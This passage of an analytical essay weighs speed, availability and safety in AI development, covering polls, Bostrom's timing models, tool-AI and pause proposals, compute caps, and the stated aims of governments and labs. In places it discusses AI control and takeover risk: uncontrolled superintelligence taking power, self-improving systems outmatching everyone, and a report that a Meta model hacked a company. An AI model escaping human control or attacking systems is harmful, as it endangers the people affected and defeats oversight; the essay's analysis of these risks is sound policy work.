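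The wording of the poll questions affects what the answers mean. Axios Harris paired slowness with getting things right and speed with making mistakes, so people who chose "slowly" may have just wanted to avoid mistakes. Fox News gave competition with China as the only reason for speed and didn't mention medicine. Pew asked about "AI", which one person may take to mean chatbots in schools and another to mean superintelligence.

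Fear of extinction probably isn't the main reason for these answers. In a late May poll, YouGov (2026) found that only 22% of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, while 65% agreed that AI will open up ways of doing things that we can't yet imagine. People can want AI to slow down because of their jobs, their children or their electricity bills.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about more powerful systems. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed without proper safeguards, a condition that makes it easy to agree. A more detailed analysis of the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that majorities considered the benefits a good reason to develop such systems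 and the risks a good reason not to. Just under half of respondents could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, so they fell short of the well-informed electorate that Häggström wants. But those who knew more about AI were more likely to consider the risks a good reason to hold back, so better information might not make people keener on faster progress.

There is much less evidence about AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found little agreement on when to build AGI, either between professions or within them. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". The paper's figure of 36 for industry professionals who preferred rapid development must be a percentage, because only about 18 respondents worked in industry. About ten worked on safety. Groups this small can show that experts disagree,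 but they can't show how common each view is.

The American polls are good evidence that Häggström's condition isn't met in the country where most of the leading developers work. They don't show what the world wants, since Americans are about 4% of its people, and people in countries with few doctors might disagree. The polls also don't show whether people who say AI is moving too quickly would accept a delay of one year or twenty, or whether they would still accept it if they were ill.

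## Whether the main benefits can come before superintelligence

People who want AI development to slow down rarely want to give up the medicines and cheap services it might bring. If AI well short of superintelligence could supply most of these benefits, a government could delay superintelligence and still satisfy component (b) of expeditious progress. The person-affecting argument for speed would then be much weaker. If only superintelligence could supply them, delaying it would also delay nearly all the benefits that make speed attractive.

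Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that limited AI is enough. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, and his case rests on three premises:

1. AI tools that fall short of AGI can deliver most of the medical and economic gains people want.
2. People can keep these tools limited and under control.
3. The wait for any gains that only superintelligence could bring is tolerable.

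He considers AI most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these traits. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. For bigger jobs, developers could combine several such tools into a system that people can monitor.

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that medicine already has human researchers and that they need powerful tools, not "a million digital geniuses". The record so far gives this some support, since the AI-designed drugs now in trials came from systems far short of superintelligence, and testing has taken longer than finding the molecules. But none of these drugs has full approval in the United States, so limited AI has not yet been shown to lower death rates.

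Aguirre concedes that people would wait longer for cures and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is justified because haste could kill everyone, while after a delay "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is true of a short delay, but if the wait lasts 20 years and people keep dying at today's rate, about 1.2 billion people, roughly 15% of everyone now alive, will die before the rewards arrive. Limited AI would have to save many of them to make the wait tolerable on the person-affecting view. His argument is much stronger on the impersonal view.

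He is least sure that people can control the tools, a problem he calls manageable "probably, in principle". Even limited AI could displace workers or help someone make chemical weapons, impersonate people or produce addictive content tailored to one person. His view also depends on the tools staying about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025. AI has advanced a long way since then, so his reassurance doesn't cover today's best tools.

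### How a lower death rate changes the best date

Bostrom's timing model shows why it matters what limited AI can do for health. Waiting is costly in the model because people die in the meantime, so anything that lowers background mortality makes delay cheaper. The risk at which it is best to launch is

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Suppose people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before launch, and safety work cuts the risk of launching by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then when that risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes about 8 months from a starting risk of 20%. If limited AI halved the yearly chance of dying before launch to 1 in 80, the risk would have to fall to 10%, and the best wait would be about 6.6 years.

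The date of the improvement matters as much as its size. These results come from the same formulas, with a starting risk of 20%:

| Change in background mortality | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 10% lower from today | 17.0% | 1.5 years |
| Halved from today | 10.0% | 6.6 years |
| Halved ten years from now | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 90% lower five years from now | 1.7% | 24 years |
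| 90% lower ten years from now | 18.6% | 8 months |

Improvements ten years away don't change the best wait in this model, because too many people would die before they came. This result depends on the model's high death rate. At the actual rate of about 0.75% a year, the best wait is about 11 years without any improvement, and halving mortality ten years from now would lengthen it to about 19.

Slow rollout weakens the effect in the same way. Suppose a treatment that could halve mortality were ready today but took 20 years to reach everyone, at a steady pace. At the model's death rate, the best wait would rise only from 8 to 10 months. If everyone got the treatment at once, it would rise to 6.6 years. Making limited AI's products widely available therefore helps the people who get them and gives everyone a better reason to be patient about superintelligence.

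Bostrom similarly argues that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, when it would be much safer. They would face five years of ordinary mortality and 45 years at a tenth of that rate, for a total risk equal to about nine and a half ordinary years.

### Why the effect is smaller in the fuller models

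Bostrom's more elaborate models include a 3% discount rate, some risk aversion and a life twice as good after the launch. In these models, safety work goes quickly just after AGI exists and then slows down. The table gives the best length for a pause once AGI exists, if AGI is five years away and risk falls 10% a year until then.

| Yearly chance of dying during the pause | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
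|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1/40 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| 1/1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1/1,400, with a 1.5% discount rate | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

In the third row, cutting mortality to a thirty-fifth of its usual level lengthens the pause by only about a year when the starting risk is 20%. In the simple model, halving mortality added almost six years.

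One of Bostrom's two reasons is that most of the safety gains come early. In this scenario, the risk falls from 20% to about 6% in the first 1.3 years of the pause. Another year of work would reduce it by only about 0.6 percentage points.

His other reason is discounting. In the simple model, people who already had the low death rate would gain nothing from a launch, so they should never accept any risk. In the fuller models, they still want the better life soon. At a 3% discount rate, a year's delay reduces its value to them by about 1.5%, which is more than the extra safety is worth. A lower discount rate makes them more patient, as the last row shows.

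He describes the pauses as longer "but not dramatically so". That is fair for low starting risks, but at a starting risk of 50% the pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.1. The effect is even larger if AGI is available now and safety work improves more slowly after the early gains. In that case, with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years with ordinary mortality and 18 years with the low rate, or almost 34 if the discount rate is also halved.

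### How likely a quick fall in mortality is

A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper objected that Bostrom shows what would follow from a fall in mortality but never estimates how likely that fall is. Bostrom models safety progress in detail, with several phases and eight scenarios, but gives other routes to longer life a few paragraphs and two tables. The critic argued that the main results therefore treat the chance of such a fall as close to zero.

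Even a modest chance of an early fall in mortality would matter. If someone had to fix the launch date now and thought there was a one-in-four chance that mortality would halve immediately, the best wait in the simple model would rise from 8 months to about 21.

Bostrom thinks a quick fall in death rates is unlikely, and he gives reasons but no numbers. New medicines have to go through long trials and then take more time to reach enough of the world to affect death rates. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away. He also expects that any sudden change in mortality around the arrival of AGI would more likely be a rise, since almost-general AI could spread biological weapons or help start a major war.

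His point about trials and rollout fits the history of medicines. But the same obstacles would delay medicines designed by superintelligence, and yet in his models death rates can fall on the day of the launch. Counting the delay only against limited AI makes an early launch look better than it is. A superintelligent system might get medicines through trials and out to patients much faster, but that needs a separate argument.

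In the forum discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal timeline to superintelligence. But he said that progress has been slow so far, and that expensive treatments would be unlikely to have much effect worldwide. AI might speed up this research before superintelligence exists, which he took as another reason to pause late, if at all. Aguirre would stop before AGI, so they disagree about whether the medical gains require the last steps towards AGI.

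Another commenter said the paper presents a false choice between building superintelligence and having no hope of becoming wiser or more capable. The commenter argued that AI without the autonomy and generality associated with AGI might still bring ambitious benefits, and that each gain in wisdom would make a reckless gamble less likely. The commenter said the main worry about this plan is that limited AI might spread destructive abilities that only something much more powerful could contain.

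### Proposals to forgo or postpone superintelligence

Aguirre wants governments to keep what he calls the Gates to AGI and superintelligence closed, partly by capping the computing power that developers may use. He would let people build superintelligence once they could guarantee its safety, so the ban need not be permanent. The guarantee would have to include a number for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

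He would also strictly limit which models developers can release for anyone to modify, because users can strip out the safeguards. Most people would then use the tools as a service. This could satisfy component (b), but it would disappoint countries that want to run models themselves.

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, makes a weaker demand. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The second condition is close to the democratic consent that Häggström asks for. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that over 50,000 people had signed.

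The Statement doesn't mention limited AI, but many of its supporters do. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases". The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" for realising AI's benefits. Neither quotation includes evidence of how much of the benefit the tools could deliver. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, describes the proposal as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures.

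The institute released a poll of Americans with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because people can decline to endorse unregulated development without opposing superintelligence.

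Supporters continued the campaign in March 2026, when a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil-society groups published shared "pro-human" principles for AI. In May, Aguirre discussed a new essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, in the podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's notes on the episode list legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation among the ways to keep tools under human control.

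Microsoft also talks about limits, but it plans to build what it calls superintelligence. In November 2025 it set up a team to build it under Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. Suleyman defines "humanist superintelligence" as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

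The team planned to begin with medical diagnosis. *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a Reuters report that Suleyman saw "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years, or by late 2028. A system that only diagnosed disease, however well, wouldn't be superintelligence in the usual sense, because it wouldn't exceed people at almost all intellectual work. If such a system saved many lives, that would be good evidence for Aguirre's claim about tools.

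But Microsoft hasn't restricted itself to medicine. *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (Axios, 2025) reports Suleyman saying that Microsoft will build safer, more human-centred frontier models, and describes the company as trying to catch up in a crowded race. Microsoft also decides for itself how much capability to give up for control, and it can change that decision.

### Changing the order instead of the pace

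Even if no one can stop superintelligence, people may still be able to influence what arrives before it. Differential development means trying to speed up protective technologies or delay dangerous ones, without necessarily changing the overall pace of progress.

Suppose that in year 5 AI will make it easy to design a deadly virus, but good defences won't exist until year 8. The world will be exposed for three years. If funders move researchers from virus design to defence, so that the defences arrive in year 6 and the design tool in year 7, the exposure disappears. The average arrival date is still year 6.5, so progress as a whole hasn't slowed.

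An early essay, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), builds on Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's idea that work on AI safety should advance faster than work on AI capability. It extends this idea to philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation. The essay describes a scenario in which people in the Middle Ages develop technology so fast that they are about to build general AI, and have to decide what to do with it without the centuries of political and moral learning that came later.

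More recent proposals are more practical. Aguirre suggests an American programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings to develop security mechanisms built into chips, mathematical proofs that an AI system has an off-switch, and AI tools that rewrite existing software to make it secure. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines AI tools that could improve people's judgement during the transition.

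Differential development is less harmful to people alive today than a general delay, because better software security is useful as soon as it exists and a medical tool can save lives whether or not superintelligence follows. On the impersonal view, it helps only if the protective technologies reduce the risk, and many technologies have mixed effects. Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of education, which produces wiser citizens but also more engineers, who speed up technological progress.

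### General methods and vague limits

The main technical objection to both limited AI and differential development is that the same methods apply to every use of AI. Better chips and training techniques improve both medical models and autonomous agents. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was mainly about this problem, because the same skill can be used to repair software or attack it.

Narrow systems are the best answer to this. A program that predicts how a drug will behave in the body can't write computer viruses, and a company can improve it by collecting better medical data. This answer doesn't work for tutors or office assistants, which have to be general to be useful. Much of the economic gain from AI will probably come from such general systems, so Aguirre's claim about tools is more convincing for medicine than for the economy as a whole.

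Removing autonomy from a general and capable model is also less secure than making it narrow. Even if the model only answers questions, a programmer can connect it to software that keeps giving it new tasks and carries out its answers. Aguirre's composite systems have a similar weakness. Each component may be safe, but he accepts that the whole would be highly general and highly capable, so its safety depends on people continuing to supervise it even though it would be faster and cheaper not to.

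Governments would also need to define the limit. Hardin gives the Statement organisers' definition, AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Developers could argue for years over which tasks count and whether their system has passed the limit. Bostrom thinks a rule that allowed AGI once it met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to write precisely enough.

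A cap on computing power is much easier to measure, and the AI industry has already tried one. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the number of calculations it could use to train a model. The purpose was commercial, but the case shows that two companies can agree on a numerical limit. They can also end one, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they renegotiated their deal. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

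A fixed cap on computing power also becomes looser over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years developers can do under the cap what would once have taken 32 times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more of the ordinary uses that the policy was meant to protect. Aguirre's preferred alternative, mathematical proof of safety, avoids this problem. But he says people can so far prove only simple properties of quite short programs, and a property such as "does not manipulate its users" is hard even to state mathematically.

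### Competitors who don't hold to the limits

If only the cautious developers accept limits, the others may reach superintelligence first. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such one-sided restraint, such as the United States slowing down while China does not, could be worse than none, because careful people would be less likely to win the race. It still thinks the global pace probably matters more than which country leads. It adds that the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so American restraint might reduce the pressure on others.

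That 2013 argument was about technology in general, and it is weaker for superintelligence if the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage. Aguirre thinks the winner would gain no such advantage, because uncontrolled AI would take power from whoever built it. He thinks a race between America and China would therefore only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". If he is right, each country has a selfish reason to stop, whatever the other does.

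The argument persuades only people who expect to lose control of superintelligence. Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that their country could control it, and they fear domination by a rival almost as much as extinction. They may well race, even though they would prefer that both sides stopped. To stop, they need an agreement that lets each side check what the other is doing.

Bostrom points out that a strictly enforced worldwide treaty would leave nowhere for development to continue, making a temporary prohibition more likely to become permanent. Looser enforcement would avoid this but allow secret development. He sees less danger in short pauses and limited agreements on safety standards. These might give researchers some months to fix an urgent problem, but not the decades that Aguirre's plan may need.

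## Which goal should come first

Bostrom and colleagues don't rank their criteria, so choices between them depend on each actor's values. For example, a country that limits its own AI while a rival advances quickly has to decide what it is willing to lose. Treating speed or availability as a primary goal means favoring it in most conflicts with other goals. People who agree on the primary goal can still disagree about how much of everything else to give up for it.

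### Ends, means and limits

An end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is something they want because of what it leads to. A daughter who wants superintelligence early so that it can cure her father wants speed as a means. If a slower path would cure him sooner, she should prefer it. A limit is a condition that a plan has to meet, such as a maximum risk of catastrophe, and a plan is not rated higher for staying well within it.

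Speed is nearly always a means to something else. A few researchers may want to see superintelligence in their lifetimes because it would be a great achievement, but the person-affecting argument for speed is that it would save lives. Broad availability is closer to an end in itself, though it has no value if people don't benefit from what is available.

The distinction matters because people can swap one means for another. If limited AI could deliver the cures, the daughter would no longer have a reason to hurry towards superintelligence, but a government that had made speed its primary goal might hurry anyway.

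### Four rules and three invented paths

Someone with several goals can combine them in at least four ways:

- Strict priority ranks paths by the most important goal alone. Other goals count only if two paths are exactly equal on that one.
- A weighted sum gives each path points for every goal and adds them up.
- Maximising within a limit rules out every path that breaks the limit, then picks the best of the rest on one goal.
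- Tie-breaking treats paths that are nearly equal on the main goal as tied, and lets another goal decide between them.

The three paths below are invented. Dates count from today, and risk is the total chance of a catastrophe on each path, including one caused by the eventual launch of superintelligence. The last column gives the share of the world's population that can use the main AI products of the day within 15 years, whatever kind of system produces them.

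| Path | Superintelligence arrives | Risk of catastrophe | People reached within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and narrow | In 5 years | 15% | 20% |
| Slower and wide | In 12 years | 8% | 70% |
| Limited AI, with superintelligence postponed | In 40 years | 3% | 60% |

The limited path reaches slightly fewer people than the wide one because its rules keep some general-purpose products off the market. In the first weighted sum below, a path gains one point for each percentage point of people it reaches, and loses one point for each year before superintelligence and one for each percentage point of risk.

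| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for speed | Fast | Wide | Limited |
| Strict priority for availability | Wide | Limited | Fast |
| Strict priority for safety | Limited | Wide | Fast |
| Weighted sum | Wide (50) | Limited (17) | Fast (0) |
| Weighted sum, with risk counting ten times as much | Limited (−10) | Wide (−22) | Fast (−135) |
| Earliest arrival, with risk of at most 10% | Wide | Limited | Ruled out |
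| Most people reached, with risk of at most 5% | Limited | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Availability, with a 10-point gap counting as a tie and speed breaking it | Wide | Limited | Fast |
| The same, with safety breaking the tie | Limited | Wide | Fast |

The fast path ranks first only if speed has strict priority or if the weighted sum subtracts more than about eight points for each year of delay. The second condition would treat one year of waiting as equal in harm to leaving 8% of humanity without AI products. The wide and limited paths are closer, and their order depends on the weight given to risk. The limited path scores higher if the sum subtracts more than 7.6 points for each percentage point of risk.

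Strict priority for speed would favor a path that arrived one day sooner over a safer path that reached three times as many people, and hardly anyone believes it should. Strict priority for safety, which *Astronomical Waste* comes close to recommending, is easier to defend because extinction is permanent, but it would also give up any benefit, however large, for a tiny reduction in risk.

A weighted sum avoids this by stating an exchange rate between goals, but officials rarely want to say in public how many people's access to medicine is worth a percentage point of extinction risk. A weighted sum also lets a large enough benefit justify any risk.

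Limits are easier to explain and enforce, but small errors can have large effects. If a new study raised the estimate of the wide path's risk from 8% to 11%, a 10% limit would rule it out, and superintelligence would come 28 years later. In the first weighted sum, the same study would lower the wide path's score from 50 to 47 without changing the choice of path. If the limit were 2%, no path would qualify, and the government would need another rule to choose among them.

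Using safety to break ties on availability can produce a cycle. Suppose a fourth path reaches 50% of people with a 1% risk. It is close enough to the limited path on availability to tie, and it wins on safety. The limited path beats the wide one in the same way. But the wide path beats the fourth because a 20-point gap in availability is too large to be a tie, so no path beats all the others.

### If someone is unsure which values are right

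Many people are unsure whether they accept the person-affecting view, the impersonal view or neither. Bostrom and Ord suggested that such a person could imagine a "moral parliament". Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain and vote.

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a view that puts speed first, 35% to one that puts safety first and 25% to one that puts availability first. In a parliament of 100 delegates divided in those proportions, the fast path would win a simple vote with 40 supporters, although the other 60 rank it last. The wide path is the natural compromise because, in head-to-head votes, it would beat the fast path by 60 to 40 and the limited path by 65 to 35. The safety delegates might agree to it in return for a promise to pause if tests went badly.

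Bostrom saw that a view with 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. He therefore proposed that delegates bargain as if each motion's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes, even though the motion with the most votes would in fact pass.

Unlike a weighted sum, the parliament doesn't need a common unit for comparing a life saved this year with a life in a million years. But nobody has fully worked out how the delegates would bargain, so two people with the same doubts could reach different results.

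### When a goal becomes a target

Organisations usually pursue a goal by measuring it, and people then work towards the measure. This is why a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Speed is easy to measure. Anyone can look up a release date or a test score, while a disaster that careful testing prevented leaves no record. Companies usually care about being ahead of their rivals, which makes the problem worse. If two companies each cut two months from their safety testing, neither gains on the other, but both release models that are less well tested.

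Access is harder to measure, and the number of users can rise while most of them gain little. In its "AI Plus" plan, China's State Council (2025) aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The devices include phones, so a farmer who replaces his old phone with one that has an AI assistant may count towards the target even if he never opens the assistant. An official could meet the target more cheaply by subsidising phones than by teaching nurses to use a diagnostic system.

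Access can also be universal in name but very unequal in practice, as the trade publication PPC Land points out in an analysis of Meta's plans. Meta intends to offer free AI to billions of people and to sell additional computing power by auction. If a bank bids $100 for an hour of computing that might save a patient's life, and the patient bids $5, which is all she has, the bank gets the hour. How much the patient loses depends on how good the free version is, which a count of users would not measure.

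Measures of results, such as how many patients recover or how many children learn to read, are better but slower. They also make it hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to AI.

The usual reply is that vague goals excuse delay, because an official who has promised only "broad benefit" has no deadline to miss. In 2003 the World Health Organization launched a campaign to get three million people in poorer countries onto HIV treatment by the end of 2005. Only about 1.3 million were on treatment by then, though that was around three times as many as at the start. The crude target was probably still better than none, since it let the public see that governments and donors had fallen short.

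Vagueness can prolong a pause as well. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group sceptical of AI pauses, complains that most people who once predicted extinction now predict mass unemployment, while American unemployment is only 4.3%. Low unemployment today is weak evidence about the dangers of future systems. But the group has identified a real problem, because people can defend a pause indefinitely by finding a new reason whenever an old one fails. A stated condition for ending the pause would prevent this. A promise to release a model once it is "sufficiently" safe needs a stated condition too, because a company in a hurry can interpret that word as it likes.

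### The cost of turbulence

The numbers in the invented example don't account for what it is like to live through rapid change. Bostrom and colleagues warn that in very turbulent conditions, existing agreements may break down and long-range planning becomes harder. Governments may rush through bad rules, or pass good ones that soon become outdated.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that the century after 1925 had taken only ten years. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

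If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But faster technological progress doesn't make people think or negotiate faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They claim that people would struggle to make good decisions about such rapid progress, not that it would be worse than the usual kind.

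A modest increase in the speed of progress can overwhelm an institution. Suppose a new kind of AI system appears every four years and a government needs two years to write suitable rules for it. The government then has up-to-date rules half the time. If a new kind appears every two years instead, each set of rules is obsolete on the day it takes effect.

Turbulence can also change who has wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish "concentration", in which a few people end up with much more than the rest, from "permutation", in which people change places. Investors normally protect themselves by owning a little of everything, but they can't buy shares in a secret start-up, and by the time they notice a new industry, they may have missed most of the gains. A poor person might expect to gain from changing places at random, but Bostrom and colleagues note that people who want to help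 the poor usually want to reduce inequality rather than make a few poor people rich at random.

This turbulence affects availability as well as safety. A drug regulator struggling with ten times as many applications can't get medicines to patients quickly, and a school can't teach well with tools that change every term. AI advisers might help both keep up. Some institutions are also slow for bad reasons, and some pressure could improve them. The argument from turbulence is therefore strongest against sudden change and gives little support to a long delay that nobody uses to prepare.

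### What governments and developers say they want

The main public documents of two governments and three developers give different roles to speed, availability and safety.

| | Speed | Availability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Means to dominance | Means to dominance | Mostly a means to wider use |
| China | Means to growth | An end, and a means to growth | Limit |
| Meta | Means to leadership and wide access | End | Expected result of wide access, with some limits |
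| OpenAI | Means | End | Limit |
| Anthropic | Means, which its chief executive now wants to restrain | Part of a broader end | Limit |

The American government's stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as President Trump puts it in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration argues on its *AI Action Plan* website that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits.

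The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in the policy archive AGORA, covers the adoption of AI as well as faster invention. According to the plan, "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, is holding AI back. It proposes places where companies can quickly test new tools. It also supports research into how AI systems work, partly so that the country can use them in defence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the plan focuses more on near-term actions than on long-term vision.

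The government's conduct fits the goal of dominance better than the goal of speed. The plan describes AI as too important "to smother in bureaucracy", but less than a year later the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Keeping powerful systems away from foreigners can serve dominance even when it slows American companies and their customers.

China's plan sets no date for superintelligence. The State Council wants AI to become a major source of economic growth by 2030 and "all people to share in the benefits". It promises to extend AI services to rural areas, explore health assistants for everyone and help poorer countries build up their own AI. The plan treats security as a limit and calls for monitoring, risk warnings and stricter management of some systems than others.

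China's conduct partly matches the plan. Its developers have published many models that anyone can download, as the plan encourages. But the plan sets numerical targets only for adoption, not for how much people benefit. A follow-up plan for manufacturing from January 2026 has a similar weakness. It calls for selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, but officials can do that without making other firms any more productive.

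Meta's position became bolder between 2025 and 2026. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg wanted to bring superintelligence to everyone but said Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), he wrote that restricting open-source AI would be a mistake. He also warned that any policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk, though he acknowledged that a longer lead might leave time for extra safety work.

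Zuckerberg expects wide access to advanced AI to produce safety by keeping power balanced. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer. This balance is harder to achieve with biological weapons. Zuckerberg proposes to control dangerous materials and change course if harmful examples emerge, but the first such example could itself be catastrophic.

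Self-improving AI raises another difficulty for Zuckerberg's plan for wide access. He says such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. A system with 1% of the world's computing power would then slightly outmatch everyone else combined, with the equivalent of 100 units against their 99. Giving everybody an agent wouldn't balance that. Zuckerberg thinks Meta and others should devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive, while using most of it for people's own goals. His plan therefore also commits Meta to the race to build self-improving AI.

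He also argues that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved how to align AI with individuals. But people often trust products that harm them, and an agent that is reliable at planning meals may not stay reliable when it becomes far more capable.

Meta has acted on some of this. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company released an open model, Muse Glimmer, that can run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and check each release against them. This formally limits him, but he controls the company, which makes it hard for the directors to oppose him. Another Meta model had recently hacked a company, and Aguirre asked why anyone should think Meta could control something far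 more capable. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

OpenAI set out its priorities most clearly in its 2018 Charter. Its goal is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this. It wants to be at the cutting edge in order to have influence. In an unusual safety provision, the Charter also says that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project with good values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. However, OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and it is still competing.

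OpenAI's newer statements put more emphasis on access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He promises to err on the side of caution when the risks are uncertain and to relax restrictions as evidence comes in. But he says OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. In practice this is a weighted sum of the two goals, and OpenAI can change the weights. The Decoder, a news site, also notes that OpenAI reserves the right to change course.

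Safety has become less prominent in OpenAI's official mission. Fortune (2026) found that the company's filings for 2016 and 2017 mentioned both safe AI and benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how organisations account for their missions, says it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety now that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it.

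*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) lists three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and argue that alignment research needs this help. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", but automated research would also speed up the progress that it might have to slow down. OpenAI has supported wide access by selling general-purpose models to the public and objecting to the limits on GPT-5.6.

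Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's founding documents committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement. This wording gives no priority to speed or access. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, adds that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The experts she interviewed said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

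The company's position on speed changed during 2026. In June it said only that the world should have the option to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention can keep up. He didn't dismiss the case for speed; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation in November included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

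Anthropic's business plans, however, favor speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing to sell shares to the public that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, that it expects to lose to rivals without it, and that it won't slow down alone. Anthropic could support a limit that binds everyone and still race until one exists without contradicting itself. But in the meantime, its competitors influence its pace more than its stated caution does.

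Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going even if they would all prefer that everyone slow down.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. People can support such tools without agreeing on when to use them. Within two months of the petition, Zuckerberg had warned against a delay of even a month, and Amodei had decided that it was time to slow down.
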